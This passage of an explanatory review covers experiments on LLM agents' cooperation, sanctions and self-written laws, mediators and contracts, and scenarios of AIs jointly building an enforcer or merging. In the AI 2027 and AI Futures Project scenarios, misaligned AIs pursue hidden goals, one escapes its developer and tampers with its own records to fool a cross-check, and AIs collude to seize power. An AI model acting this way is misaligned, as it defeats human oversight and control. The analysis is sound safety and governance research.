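Niranjani and colleagues compared these rules with rules from an outside optimiser, a program that asked the same language model for new rules, tested them in simulated games and kept the ones that scored best. For the public goods game, the optimiser produced three instructions: contribute all 10 tokens, spend 1 token on punishing a player who contributed less, and announce every round that you will contribute fully. Groups given the optimiser's rules scored 0.472 on a scale that mostly reflected average wealth. Groups that wrote their own rules scored 0.376, and groups without rules scored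 about 0.336.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from the punishment instruction. No agent spent any tokens on punishment in any of the public goods runs. A group that always contributed everything would have scored about 0.475, so agents with the optimiser's rules must have contributed nearly everything. They may have done so because they expected punishment, or because the rules told them to contribute 10 tokens. Running the same rules without the punishment instruction would show which.

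When the pot shrank by a quarter instead of growing, the optimiser's rules led to the lowest score. Agents with those rules kept contributing and scored 0.477, while groups without rules scored 0.513. Groups that wrote their own rules scored 0.536, because their agents could adjust them when contributing became wasteful.

Agents had a reason not to punish free riders, because every ten rounds the simulation eliminated the player with the least wealth. If five players contribute everything and one contributes nothing, each contributor gets 12.5 tokens and the free rider gets 22.5. A contributor that spends 1 token on punishment would drop to 11.5 and be next in line for elimination, while the other contributors would benefit without spending anything. This explanation is simpler than the one Niranjani and colleagues suggest, which is that a self-governing group is reluctant to pass sanctions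 against its own members.

The comparison also favoured the optimiser. Its instructions described the punishment action and explained the score, and the instructions for evaluating its rules included a question about whether they used punishment strategically. The agents' instructions mentioned punishment for playing the game but not for proposing rules. Only the ten public goods runs had a dedicated action for paying to punish. Agents on the grid could attack or steal, and traders could do little more than refuse a deal.

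### Would agents pay for a central enforcer?

The rules the agents wrote suggest that they were not generally reluctant to pass sanctions. By a keyword count in the appendix, 29 of the 30 groups adopted administrative penalties, although the main text puts this at roughly half. For example, offenders could lose part of their share of resources. Under one group's rules, the overseer would track every agent's contributions and apply the penalties automatically. A group of traders adopted warnings followed by a "performance improvement plan".

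Nothing in the simulation applied these penalties. Its only overseer was the routine that eliminated the weakest player, and this routine didn't use the agents' rules.

If the agents had had an enforcer, it would have solved the second-order problem, because no agent would have fallen behind by punishing others. In the public goods game, each agent gets 10 tokens a round if nobody contributes and 15 if everybody does. Each could therefore pay an enforcer almost 5 tokens a round and still come out ahead, provided the enforcer made everyone contribute. A fine of 8 tokens would be enough, since an agent gains 7.5 by keeping its tokens when the others contribute.

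However, the votes are only weak evidence that agents want a central enforcer. The rules assumed an enforcer that was free, accurate and always obedient, so the agents never had to weigh its cost or the risk of misuse. The agents may also have been imitating human workplace policies. One group voted to reduce a penalty from 10% to 5% to help offenders recover, apparently without noticing that nobody had applied the penalty before.

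A group could show real demand by voting for an enforcer that charges every member a fee. The vote would have to bind everyone, because if the fee were voluntary, each agent would prefer the others to pay it, and the second-order problem would return.

The evidence that agents would benefit from an enforcer is stronger than the evidence that they would ask for one. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of five agents in which one could act as a manager, who could see individual contributions and punish or reward them. Without a manager, Grok 3 agents contributed something in 16% of cases, and with one they always did. The manager may not explain all of that increase, because the agents with a manager could also talk to one another, and in a separate test, talking alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5% to 95%.

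A fairer comparison comes from groups that mixed several models and could talk whether or not they had a manager. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in groups that included Qwen Plus, the least cooperative model, but made almost no difference in the one mix without it. An enforcer therefore seems most useful when some members would otherwise cheat. However, the experimenters created the manager's role, and the agents at most chose who filled it.

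Among people, central enforcement can also prevent some abuses. When members of a group punish one another, some punish cooperators. In an experiment by the economist Ernst Fehr and a colleague, such punishment almost disappeared when judges decided on the sanctions.

### Laws that run as code

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents a working enforcer. The experiment builds on GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource, such as a lake of fish, and have to avoid exhausting it. Five agents fish for up to 12 rounds. The fish they leave in the lake double after each round, up to the lake's capacity. If the capacity is 100, the agents can take 50 fish every round, because the 50 they leave grow back to 100. Each agent needs 7 fish a round, so the group needs 35. An agent that catches too few and has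 no savings starves.

In Rehm's version, agents can also write laws as short Python programs. A law can limit catches, move savings between agents, manage a common treasury or remove a member. The software tests each proposal, then shows the agents a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. If a majority votes for the law, it runs automatically in every later round until the agents repeal or amend it. When a law limits catches, the software confiscates anything above the limit unless the agents choose a lower penalty. Because the software enforces the laws, no agent has to pay to punish another, so there is no second-order dilemma.

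Rehm tested eight models from four developers, running each five times on every lake, with and without the power to pass laws. A group counted as surviving intact if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if it had removed a member.

| Lake's final capacity | Fish the group can take each round without depleting the lake | Fish the group needs | Survived intact without laws | Survived intact with laws |
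|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

On the richest lake, laws raised the number of intact groups from 21 of 40 to 30 of 40. If laws made no difference, a gap this large would arise about 3.5% of the time (p = .035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely, and after correction p rises to .211. The benefit is plausible but not well established. The effect also varied between models. Without laws, all five groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents overfished until the lake collapsed, but with laws, four of the five survived intact. For Mistral Small 4, laws reduced the number of intact groups from three to one.

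Agents readily chose enforcement in this setting. Limits on catches made up 47% of the 2,171 proposals across the three lakes, and agents passed 35% of these limits, the highest rate of any main type of law. This is stronger evidence than the unenforced penalties in Niranjani and colleagues' experiment, because agents that voted for a limit were then bound by it. But the experimenters had built the enforcer, and it was free and incorruptible.

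### Voting to remove a member

The poorest lake can feed four agents but not five, so removing one early could save the rest. Across the three lakes, 17% of proposals would have removed at least one agent immediately, but agents passed only 1.6% of those proposals.

Many of these proposals deserved to fail. On the poorest lake, 91 of the 118 proposals for immediate removal would have expelled two or more members, although a healthy lake could feed four. Agents passed only one of the 91. It was described as a lottery, but its code selected agents by how long they had been in the group. It expelled four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four had voted for it. The remaining agent survived to the end.

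To find out what decided these votes, Rehm took a law from one of the games and asked all eight models to vote on several versions of it. The law limited catches when the fish stock fell below a threshold and removed any agent that couldn't get enough to survive. When the removal took effect immediately and the ballot named the agent to be removed, 8% of individual votes were in favor. When the removal would happen only if the stock fell further and the ballot named nobody, 55% were in favor. If five agents voted independently at these rates, a majority would pass the immediate version about 0.5% of the time and the deferred version about 59% of the time.

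This comparison changes both the timing and the naming, so Rehm ran a follow-up to separate them.

| Share of votes for the law | Ballot doesn't name the victim | Ballot names the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Removal happens immediately | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Removal happens later, if the stock falls | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Delay had a larger effect than naming an agent on the ballot. Naming mattered mainly when the ballot named the voter, which cut support for a deferred removal from 54% to 15%. When it named another agent, support fell only from 56% to 51%.

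The summary on the deferred ballot described the removal, and two-thirds of voters mentioned it when they explained their vote, so most agents had not overlooked it. Rehm concludes that the form of a choice matters more than the agents' ethical beliefs.

But agents have some reason to prefer a deferred law, because it may never remove anyone. They passed 66 such laws, and only 24 of them were in runs that later removed a member, compared with 28 of the 31 laws that named a victim. A delayed removal can also come too late to help. On the poorest lake, all seven groups that first removed a member in the first three rounds survived intact, compared with one of the six that waited until the seventh round or later. These numbers are small, and the groups that acted early may have been better organised anyway.

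Exile in this experiment also differs from punishment because the exiled agent may have broken no rule. In another of Rehm's tests, half of the votes supported removing another agent. Support fell to 40% when the instructions added that the removed agent would not survive for long. It fell to 22.5% when they added that removal required a documented violation and a prior warning, since the ballot mentioned neither. The agents' refusal to expel a member for being surplus is therefore weak evidence about whether they would punish a cheat.

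### Niceness, wording or ability?

Developers train language models to be considerate, so agents may avoid punishing others because they have learned not to cause harm. This could explain why the models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* preferred rewards, but it fits Rehm's results less well. Rehm's agents drafted hundreds of laws that would expel members. Their support barely fell when a law named another agent as the victim but fell sharply when it named the voter, which looks more like self-interest than kindness.

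*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested the idea more directly by adding a punishment stage to a public goods game. With this stage, people contributed about 12 tokens more in the final round, while language-model agents contributed 0.25 to 2.32 fewer. The researchers tried four labels for the sanction to see whether the harsh word "punishment" had caused the drop, and concluded that the sanction's cost, not its name, had reduced cooperation.

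Agents may also have less reason than people to spend resources on punishment if it doesn't change the offender's behaviour. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) found that sanctions in a simulated town of Grok agents had no observable effect on the agents that received them.

Wording changed how agents behaved in some experiments. In Rehm's tests, agents on the poorest lake accepted their own removal in 34% of votes. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. The note about duty also praised agents that make such sacrifices and promised that the community would survive, so it changed more than the tone. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found a smaller effect when they described their game as a community project. Free-riding by o1-mini agents fell from 69% to 46%, but the agents joined the group with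 sanctions as rarely as before.

The rules of a game can affect the outcome as much as its wording does. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave language-model buyers and sellers the same goods, values and costs in five kinds of market. They achieved 89% of the possible gains when a central procedure matched their bids, and 56% when they bargained in pairs. So an experiment with one prompt and one set of rules is a poor guide to what agents would choose under others.

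Weak reasoning explains some of the failures too. On Rehm's poorest lake, letting agents reason at length before they acted raised intact survival from 2.5% to 27.5%. They passed 62% of all proposals instead of 24%, and 87% of catch limits instead of 33%. All eleven intact groups had reduced their membership. A treasury of 100 units raised survival by the same amount without extra reasoning, and ten of the eleven intact groups with a treasury kept all five members. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised survival only to 15%, so needing a majority was not the only obstacle. None of these experiments used the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which would probably write better laws.

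Reasoning helped agents pass laws in one experiment, but o1-mini, a reasoning model, avoided sanctions in the other. This may be because the experiments offered different choices. An o1-mini agent could keep its tokens by staying out of the group with sanctions, whereas a fishing law binds every agent, including those that voted against it. A self-interested agent has good reason to avoid enforcement that applies only to volunteers and to support enforcement that also restrains everyone else. If this explains the difference, more capable agents might rarely volunteer to punish one another but still vote for binding rules. Nobody has yet tested this by giving the same models both choices.

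## How could agents build an overseer together, and who would check it?

In Rehm's fishing experiment, the experimenters' software enforced every law the agents passed. Agents without such software would have to build an enforcer themselves, and each would want to be sure it didn't favour the others. How much they would need to trust it depends on how much power it has.

### Mediators

A mediator needs very little power. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define it as a reliable third party that follows a known plan and can ask agents for the right to act on their behalf. It can't force them to use it instead of acting for themselves.

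In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before, the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate their decision to it, and defects for an agent that delegates alone.

| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If B acts for itself, the mediator defects for A, so A gets what it would get by defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and it is better if B delegates too. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because neither agent gains by delegating alone.

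The agents only have to understand the mediator's plan, so they don't need to read each other's code. But the mediator must be able to act for them. If it could only recommend cooperation, each agent would still gain 1 by ignoring the advice.

Larger groups have to decide how strict the mediator should be. In the public goods game with four agents, it could contribute everyone's 10 units if all four delegate and contribute nothing otherwise. An agent that stays out then gets 10 instead of 20, so it has no reason to stay out. But one stubborn agent would stop the other three from gaining anything. A more forgiving mediator could also contribute when only three agents delegate, which would give each of them 15. The agent that stayed out would then get 25, so each agent would want to stay out while the other three delegate.

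Agents might also leave as a group. If two agents left the strict mediator and contributed their combined 20 units, they would produce 40, but this would be split among all four agents. Each would get 10, the same as if nobody had contributed. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that mediators can make good outcomes stable against groups leaving in a wide range of situations. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz apply the idea to networks in *Routing Mediators*, where a mediator could choose routes for everyone who lets it.

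### Contracts

Agents can also sign a contract that changes their payoffs. If a defector has to pay a cooperator 2, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes this game:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does, so cooperation is the dominant action. Any payment above 1 would have the same effect. Since both agents then cooperate, neither has to pay.

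The same idea works in the public goods game, where an agent gains 5 by keeping its units. If each contributor collects 2 from each of the other three agents, an agent that contributes gives up that 5 but collects 6. When all four contribute, the payments cancel out. No agent has to give up anything to punish a free rider, so the second-order problem disappears, provided that something makes the free rider pay.

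Contracts can also produce deals that no mediator could. In an example from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), A can do either something worth 10 to B and nothing to A, or something worth 1 to A and nothing to B. A mediator can't get A to help B, because A does better by acting for itself. But if B commits to paying A 5 for its help, each ends up with 5.

Payments require something that both agents value, which may be hard to find if their goals differ greatly. Both agents may also have to sign the payment agreement. Tewolde and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical result that players don't end up cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma when each promises payments on its own.

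### Letting models design the rules

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models could design mediators and contracts themselves. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The models played four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a game about trusting a business partner, and one in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other. The researchers instructed the models to maximise their own points.

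Each agent first proposed a mediator or a contract. The agents then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won. Finally, each agent decided whether to use the winning proposal, by delegating to the mediator or accepting the contract, and played the game once.

For comparison, the models also played without any arrangement, played repeatedly with the same partners, or changed partners every round and saw records of their new partners' behaviour. The table shows how much of the possible gain they achieved, from 0% if everyone defected to 100% if everyone cooperated. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which higher-scoring models became more common.

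| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Same partners repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their own records | 32% | – |
| New partners, with records of their past partners too | 23% | – |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without an arrangement, the newer models nearly always defected. Selection then drove out GPT-4o, which still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. With a mediator or contract, selection favoured cooperation, because cooperating had become the selfish choice. Willis and colleagues found the opposite in large groups, where selfish instructions took over. The results improved because models that used the arrangements badly became rarer, not because any model learned during the simulation.

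Mediators did worse than contracts in the equal mix mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best choice, but then picked an action at random in order to "stay unpredictable".

Reputation helped surprisingly little. The models even cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Repeated play with the same partners reached 99% after selection without a mediator or contract, so agents that expect to keep meeting may not need an overseer. An overseer is more useful when partners change or a single betrayal could be decisive.

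Most of the proposals were good. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as any other action, whatever the other players did, compared with 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the trust game, most models' contracts achieved this only 50% to 67% of the time.

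A group needs only one good proposal that everyone supports, so the agents didn't all need to be good designers. In six of the eight combinations of game and arrangement, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Players then accepted the winning contracts at even higher rates.

Contracts can still leave some players badly off. When contracts were available, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned an average of 114% of the full cooperative payoff, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. In the public goods game, Claude averaged less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed, though this figure has a wide margin of error. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

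All these results depend on the experimenters' software, which followed the winning mediator's plan exactly, monitored every action and transferred every payment. No agent could bribe the mediator, hide from it or refuse to pay. The models therefore only had to choose a design for the mediator, in small games whose payoffs everyone knew.

### Building an enforcer under joint watch

Agents without such software could try to build an enforcer in four steps:

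1. They agree on its rules and design.
2. They build it at a site that all of them can watch.
3. They test it and check that the system they have built matches the design.
4. They hand over power to it gradually, and each side continues only after it has seen the others do their part.

The most detailed accounts of how advanced AIs might build an overseer together are fictional. In the 2025 scenario AI 2027, an American and a Chinese AI both secretly pursue goals their developers never intended. To avoid a war, they propose that a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1 replace them both. The two governments believe it will serve both countries, and America replaces its old chips under international monitoring. But Consensus-1 actually carries out a compromise between the two AIs' goals, and later kills almost everyone.

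The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a different Consensus-1, which enforces an agreement among AIs that continue to exist. Elara-3 serves the United States, Deep-2 has great influence in China, and Agent-4 has escaped from its American developer. The three secretly agree that Deep-2 will get half of outer space and the other two a quarter each. Consensus-1 has to enforce this deal and a public treaty that limits AI development.

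In this scenario, Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips. The AIs want new chips that can't run anything else, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a new AI. Foreign inspectors check the datacentres, and intelligence agencies search for hidden ones. The economy suffers badly. Governments lift the restrictions on cables once tamper-resistant devices let auditors confirm that servers aren't training AI, and the datacentres gradually reopen. While the parties are still building a joint enforcer, they may therefore have to rely on ordinary arms control, at great expense.

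The two scenarios aren't independent evidence that AIs would choose this solution, because the AI Futures Project took the idea for the second from AI 2027. The project also tried other endings, including one without Consensus-1, but ran into problems with them. The scenario's writer wasn't sure whether this reflected a lack of imagination or "some genuinely interesting feature of reality".

### Cheating during the handover

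An agent might pretend to hand over power to the enforcer, wait for its rival to really do so, and then attack. AI 2027 argues that a gradual handover can make this unattractive, because the enforcer would use the power it had already received against the side that broke the agreement.

In the table's example, each side starts with a military strength of 100. The example assumes that the enforcer works properly and that strengths can be added together.

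| Share that each side has handed over | Strength the cheat keeps | Strength it faces |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 90 | 110 |
| 30% | 70 | 130 |
| 50% | 50 | 150 |

For instance, once each side has handed over 30%, a side that cheated would have to fight its rival's remaining 70 plus the total of 60 that the two sides have given the enforcer. Each step therefore makes cheating less tempting.

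Handing weapons to an enforcer is also safer than destroying them. If A and B each have 100 units and B destroys 10, A can break the agreement with 100 units against B's 90. If B gives those 10 to the enforcer instead, A still faces 100 units, 90 from B and 10 from the enforcer, so going first is less risky for B.

Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss the more general problem of disarmament, in which players take turns giving up options. Each player has to verify the other's last step before taking the next, and nobody should ever gain by stopping. Such a schedule doesn't always exist, and it can be very hard to compute whether one does. But cooperation is always possible if players can also give up particular ways of choosing at random among their options. AI agents could do this by taking turns committing lines of code that rule out those ways of choosing.

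The possibility of a surprise attack makes the handover more dangerous. Suppose two sides start with 100 units of force each, and an attacker can destroy 40% of the forces it faces before they respond. With no handover, the attacker would have 100 units against 60. Once each side has handed over 10% of its strength, the attacker would face both the other side and the overseer, and would have 90 against 66. It loses its advantage only once each side has handed over a quarter, but even the early steps reduce the temptation to attack.

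Agents could also hide some of their computers. AI 2027 argues that this would be risky, because most of a country's own infrastructure would soon be used to search for treaty violations. In the example, a side that had hidden 5 units would face 195 once the rest had been handed over. But relative strength matters less if a few computers are enough to design a devastating weapon. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, inspectors also have to watch for biological weapons, which requires mass surveillance.

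### Who guards the guardian?

Even if everyone completes the handover honestly, the enforcer may abuse its power. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz's (2007) Nobel lecture in economics, discusses a question from the Roman author Juvenal. Juvenal suggested that husbands who don't trust their wives gain nothing by posting guards, because they can't trust the guards either. Plato, by contrast, had thought it absurd that a city's guardians should need oversight.

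If every guard needs another guard, the chain ends only with someone who behaves well without supervision. Hurwicz's theory allows for such people. His son summarised it as including "interveners", who act altruistically, according to MPR News' *Leonid Hurwicz explained* (2007).

AI agents might be able to build an overseer to enforce their agreement. Others can bribe or threaten human officials through their careers, families and friends. An artificial overseer could in principle care only about upholding the agreement, so a bribe would be worthless to it. But the agents would then depend on having given it the right goals.

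The agents could also avoid an endless chain of overseers by keeping the power to replace the enforcer that watches them. They would still have to decide how many votes this takes. If a majority is enough, two of three agents could dismiss an honest enforcer to rob the third. If the vote has to be unanimous, an agent that benefits from a corrupt enforcer could block its removal.

### Hidden flaws

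An enforcer may have the wrong goals because its designers made a mistake, or because one of them put in a back door. Testing can miss a rare flaw. If a flaw affects one situation in a million and inspectors test 100,000 random situations, they have about a 90% chance of missing it. A back door is worse because the agent that planted it can choose when to trigger it.

Designing the overseer together helps agents catch flaws, because each side has a reason to look for ones that favour the others. It helps less with mistakes that nobody understands. Even the AIs in the AI Futures Project's scenario aren't entirely confident that they have built their deal into Consensus-1's goals. Agents that built an enforcer today would take a much larger risk, because they couldn't prove how its neural network would behave.

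*AI 2027* assumes that this problem has been solved. It argues that if developers can reliably make a superintelligent AI follow a specification, they can also make one follow a treaty. *AI 2027 Response* questions whether AIs could pass on their goals in this way, because a model's values are spread throughout its network and extracting them could take too much computing power. Two AIs might therefore prefer to fight, or agree to eliminate one of them at random.

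This objection is strongest against a successor that has to balance everything its makers care about. An enforcer that only limits how many chips each side may use doesn't need a complete account of anyone's values. With Russian roulette, as with the die roll in the LessWrong debate, the AIs would still need an enforcer to make the loser accept the result.

### Unequal ability to check

A joint inspection doesn't protect an agent that can't understand what it is inspecting. In AI 2027, humans can confirm that America has replaced its chips, but they can't tell what goals the new system has. The AI Futures Project says the AIs' deal is safe because the AIs designed Consensus-1 themselves. Many world leaders also trust it and are eventually betrayed.

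Using an AI checker may not solve this. Earlier in the same scenario, the American government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against its developers. But Agent-4 has altered its own records and draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious behaviour, so the human experts find the results ambiguous.

A weaker party may accept an enforcer it can't check if the alternative is bad enough. A party that would get 40 under an honest enforcer, nothing under a rigged one, and 20 from war should accept if it thinks the enforcer is more than 50% likely to be honest. If it would get only 10 from war, the threshold falls to 25%. Its agreement is therefore weak evidence that the enforcer is fair.

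The weaker party could instead insist on a simpler design that it can understand, even if it is less capable. It could also ask for proofs that it can check. Stronger parties would have reason to agree only if they needed the weaker party's consent, for example because it controlled important factories or could do serious damage in a war.

### After the balance of power changes

An agreement that suits every agent now may stop suiting one that becomes much stronger. According to the AI Futures Project, each misaligned AI would do best to cooperate while that helped it, then seize power once it could do so alone. In the project's scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 can trust each other at first because neither can succeed alone. Their agreement with Elara-3 needs an enforcer because Elara-3 might soon become powerful enough to defeat them both.

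An enforcer could also have prevented the war in the earlier two-year example. There, B attacks because A is about to become much stronger and B can't trust A to pay it enough next year. If an enforcer could make A pay, both would be better off than if they fought.

This works only if the enforcer is still stronger than A in the second year. So it must either grow as fast as the strongest agent or stop that agent from growing. Consensus-1 does the second by imposing a speed limit on AI development.

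A very strong enforcer is harder to remove if something goes wrong. Suppose three agents keep strengths of 50, 25 and 25 after the handover. The enforcer needs a strength above 75 to stop any two of them from breaking the agreement together, but below 100 so that all three together can overpower it. With ten agents of strength 10 each, an enforcer that could resist any nine but not all ten would need a strength between 90 and 100. A small change in anyone's strength could then make the enforcer too weak to do its job or too strong to remove.

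### One enforcer or several?

With a single enforcer, one fault or successful hack can also affect everyone at once. Agents could reduce this risk by building three enforcers and requiring two to agree before any agent is punished. The table is based on the assumptions that each enforcer has a 1% chance of punishing an innocent agent and a 1% chance of missing a violation, and that their errors are independent.

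| Arrangement | Chance of punishing an innocent agent | Chance of missing a violation |
|---|---|---|
| One enforcer | 1% | 1% |
| Three, any of which can punish | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Three, two of which must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Three, all of which must agree | 0.0001% | 3% |

Requiring two of the three enforcers to agree makes both kinds of error about 33 times less likely. The benefit would be much smaller if all three were copies of one model, since they would probably make the same mistakes. The agents could instead use enforcers built by different developers, but they would then have to make sure that no two of them colluded.

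### A narrow enforcer or a ruler?

Many of these problems are less serious if the enforcer can do very little. To enforce the contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could hold a deposit of 2 from each agent, then either return the deposit or give it to an agent that the depositor cheated. It wouldn't need weapons or a police force, and even if it were corrupt, it could take only the deposits.

A general ruler could also enforce such contracts, but the agents would have to trust it with much more.

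| | Narrow enforcer | General ruler |
|---|---|---|
| **Powers** | Moves deposits or controls access to one resource | Can use force and make new rules |
| **What agents must check** | Written rules, much of them in ordinary code | The goals and judgement of an advanced AI |
| **Unexpected events** | Agents have to renegotiate | It decides for itself |
| **Possible damage** | Limited to what it holds | Everything the agents have |

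Deposits work best when agents have little to gain by cheating and the enforcer can usually detect it. If cheating is worth 100 and the enforcer catches half of all cheats, the deposit must be above 200 to deter cheating, which some agents may be unable to afford. If cheating would let an agent defeat everyone else, no deposit would be large enough, because the agent could take it back.

Even a narrow rule can require broad powers. To enforce a limit on computing power, an overseer may have to search buildings, monitor factories and overpower any agent that resists. The AI Futures Project compares Consensus-1 to a government that people obey because it stops their neighbours from stealing. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes Consensus-1 as an "Earth-ruling superintelligence" with a robotic police force that keeps each AI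 to its share of space and enforces ordinary property rights.

Unexpected events give agents a reason to allow an enforcer more freedom. If a treaty limits the number of chips and someone finds a much more efficient way to train AI, an enforcer that only counts chips becomes useless. One that can reinterpret the treaty could respond at once, but it could also use that freedom to take more power. The agents could make its powers expire unless everyone renews them, although an agent that had grown stronger in the meantime might refuse to renew them.

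A narrow enforcer is therefore most promising for routine dealings such as trade or sharing a budget. In the simulated laboratory, a short program with sole control of the job queue could stop any agent from exceeding its share, and every agent could read the program's rules. An agreement about military power would need an enforcer that no agent could defeat, and the agents would have to get the enforcer's goals right before giving it that power.

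## Would AIs merge into one agent, and where would that leave humans?

Agents that build an overseer remain separate, so they have to keep it strong and honest for as long as they exist. They could instead merge, replacing themselves with a single agent that pursues a compromise between their goals. If all powerful AIs merged, they would no longer need laws or an overseer to keep the peace among them, and humans would depend on what that one agent wanted.

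### Trade or merge

The computer engineer Wei Dai, who later wrote the LessWrong post that started the 2019 debate, described this possibility in *trade or merge?*, a 2008 mailing-list message. Two companies that want to work together can trade or merge, and both options have ongoing costs. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce their contracts, and miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs, but the new company has to stop its managers and staff from pursuing their own interests at its expense. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs.

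Dai thought merging would suit AIs better than it suits companies. Two AIs could build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, which score how much each AI likes every outcome, as payoffs do in a game. They could then hand it all their information and property. They would have to check the new AI only while building it, which Dai considered much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

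Suppose two AIs lose 10 units of resources a year to bargaining and enforcement when they trade, while building and checking a joint successor takes 60 units once. After six years, merging has saved more than it used, and the initial 60 units would matter little to AIs that expect to last for centuries. Any two AIs could reason the same way, so Dai suggested that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one, which he called a singleton.

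This comparison leaves out how much an AI could lose in a bad merger. An AI can stop trading with a partner that cheats, but it can't take back what it has given to a flawed successor. Suppose an AI gets 45 from trade, 50 from an honest merger and nothing from a rigged one. Merging is better only if the chance of a rigged merger is below 10%. If the AI could get 49 from trade, the chance would have to be below 2%. AIs that are good at trading therefore have less reason to merge.

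Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can change their own goals. A group of them could agree to adopt the same combined utility function. Each would want proof that the others had changed, which a trusted third party could provide. But when only two groups are left, no third party remains, so Dai thought the process might stop there. The last two groups would have to build a neutral inspector together or stay separate.

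### Two implications for AI safety

Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. He concluded that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves, so efforts to preserve human legal institutions in an age of powerful AI would probably be futile.

The other was that making an AI safe could make it less competitive. Many researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning people can shut them down or change them. Suppose A's developer can shut A down, while nobody controls B. B won't give its property to a successor that A's developer could switch off. But if the successor has no off switch, A's developer loses control. If merging brings a large advantage, corrigible AIs could lose out to AIs that are free to merge, and developers would face pressure to give up control.

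Two corrigible AIs with different developers face a milder version of the problem. They could merge if their developers agreed to control the successor jointly, but the developers would then have to decide who may switch it off and when.

### Adding up utilities

A merged agent that serves A and B would choose the plan with the highest value of

w_A × U_A + w_B × U_B

where U_A and U_B are the two utility functions and the weights w_A and w_B show how much each counts. The case for this formula comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. As Critch and Russell (2017) explain in *Servant of Many Masters*, if A and B have the same beliefs, every plan that leaves no room for a Pareto improvement maximises such a sum for some choice of fixed weights. The reverse is easy to see. If both weights are positive, a change that helped one agent without hurting the other would raise the sum,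 so the plan with the highest sum leaves no such change to make.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and the choice of weights can make a very large difference. In the earlier bargaining example, A gets x and B gets 10 − x/2, where x can be any number from 0 to 10.

| A's weight | B's weight | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | Anything from 0 to 10 | 10 minus half of A's payoff |
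| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 10 |

Lowering A's weight from 0.4 to 0.3 takes A from its best outcome to its worst. An equal split of about 6.7 each is possible only if A's weight is exactly one third. Even then, the merged agent needs an extra rule to choose among the tied plans. A and B would probably argue about the weights as they argued about which division was fair.

A participant in the 2019 discussion pointed out that the merged agent might ignore one goal entirely because the other is easier to achieve. Suppose the weights are equal, and a unit of energy produces 1 unit of what A wants or 2 units of what B wants. The merged agent spends all its energy on B's goal. If it then discovers how to produce what A wants three times as efficiently, it switches all its energy to A's goal. Neither agent could have known this when they agreed on the weights. The switch would be less extreme if each extra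 unit mattered less to an agent than the last, as is true of most things people want.

### When the agents have different beliefs

Fixed weights stop working well if A and B disagree about the facts. Andrew Critch proved this in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), and his later paper with Stuart Russell gives an example. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

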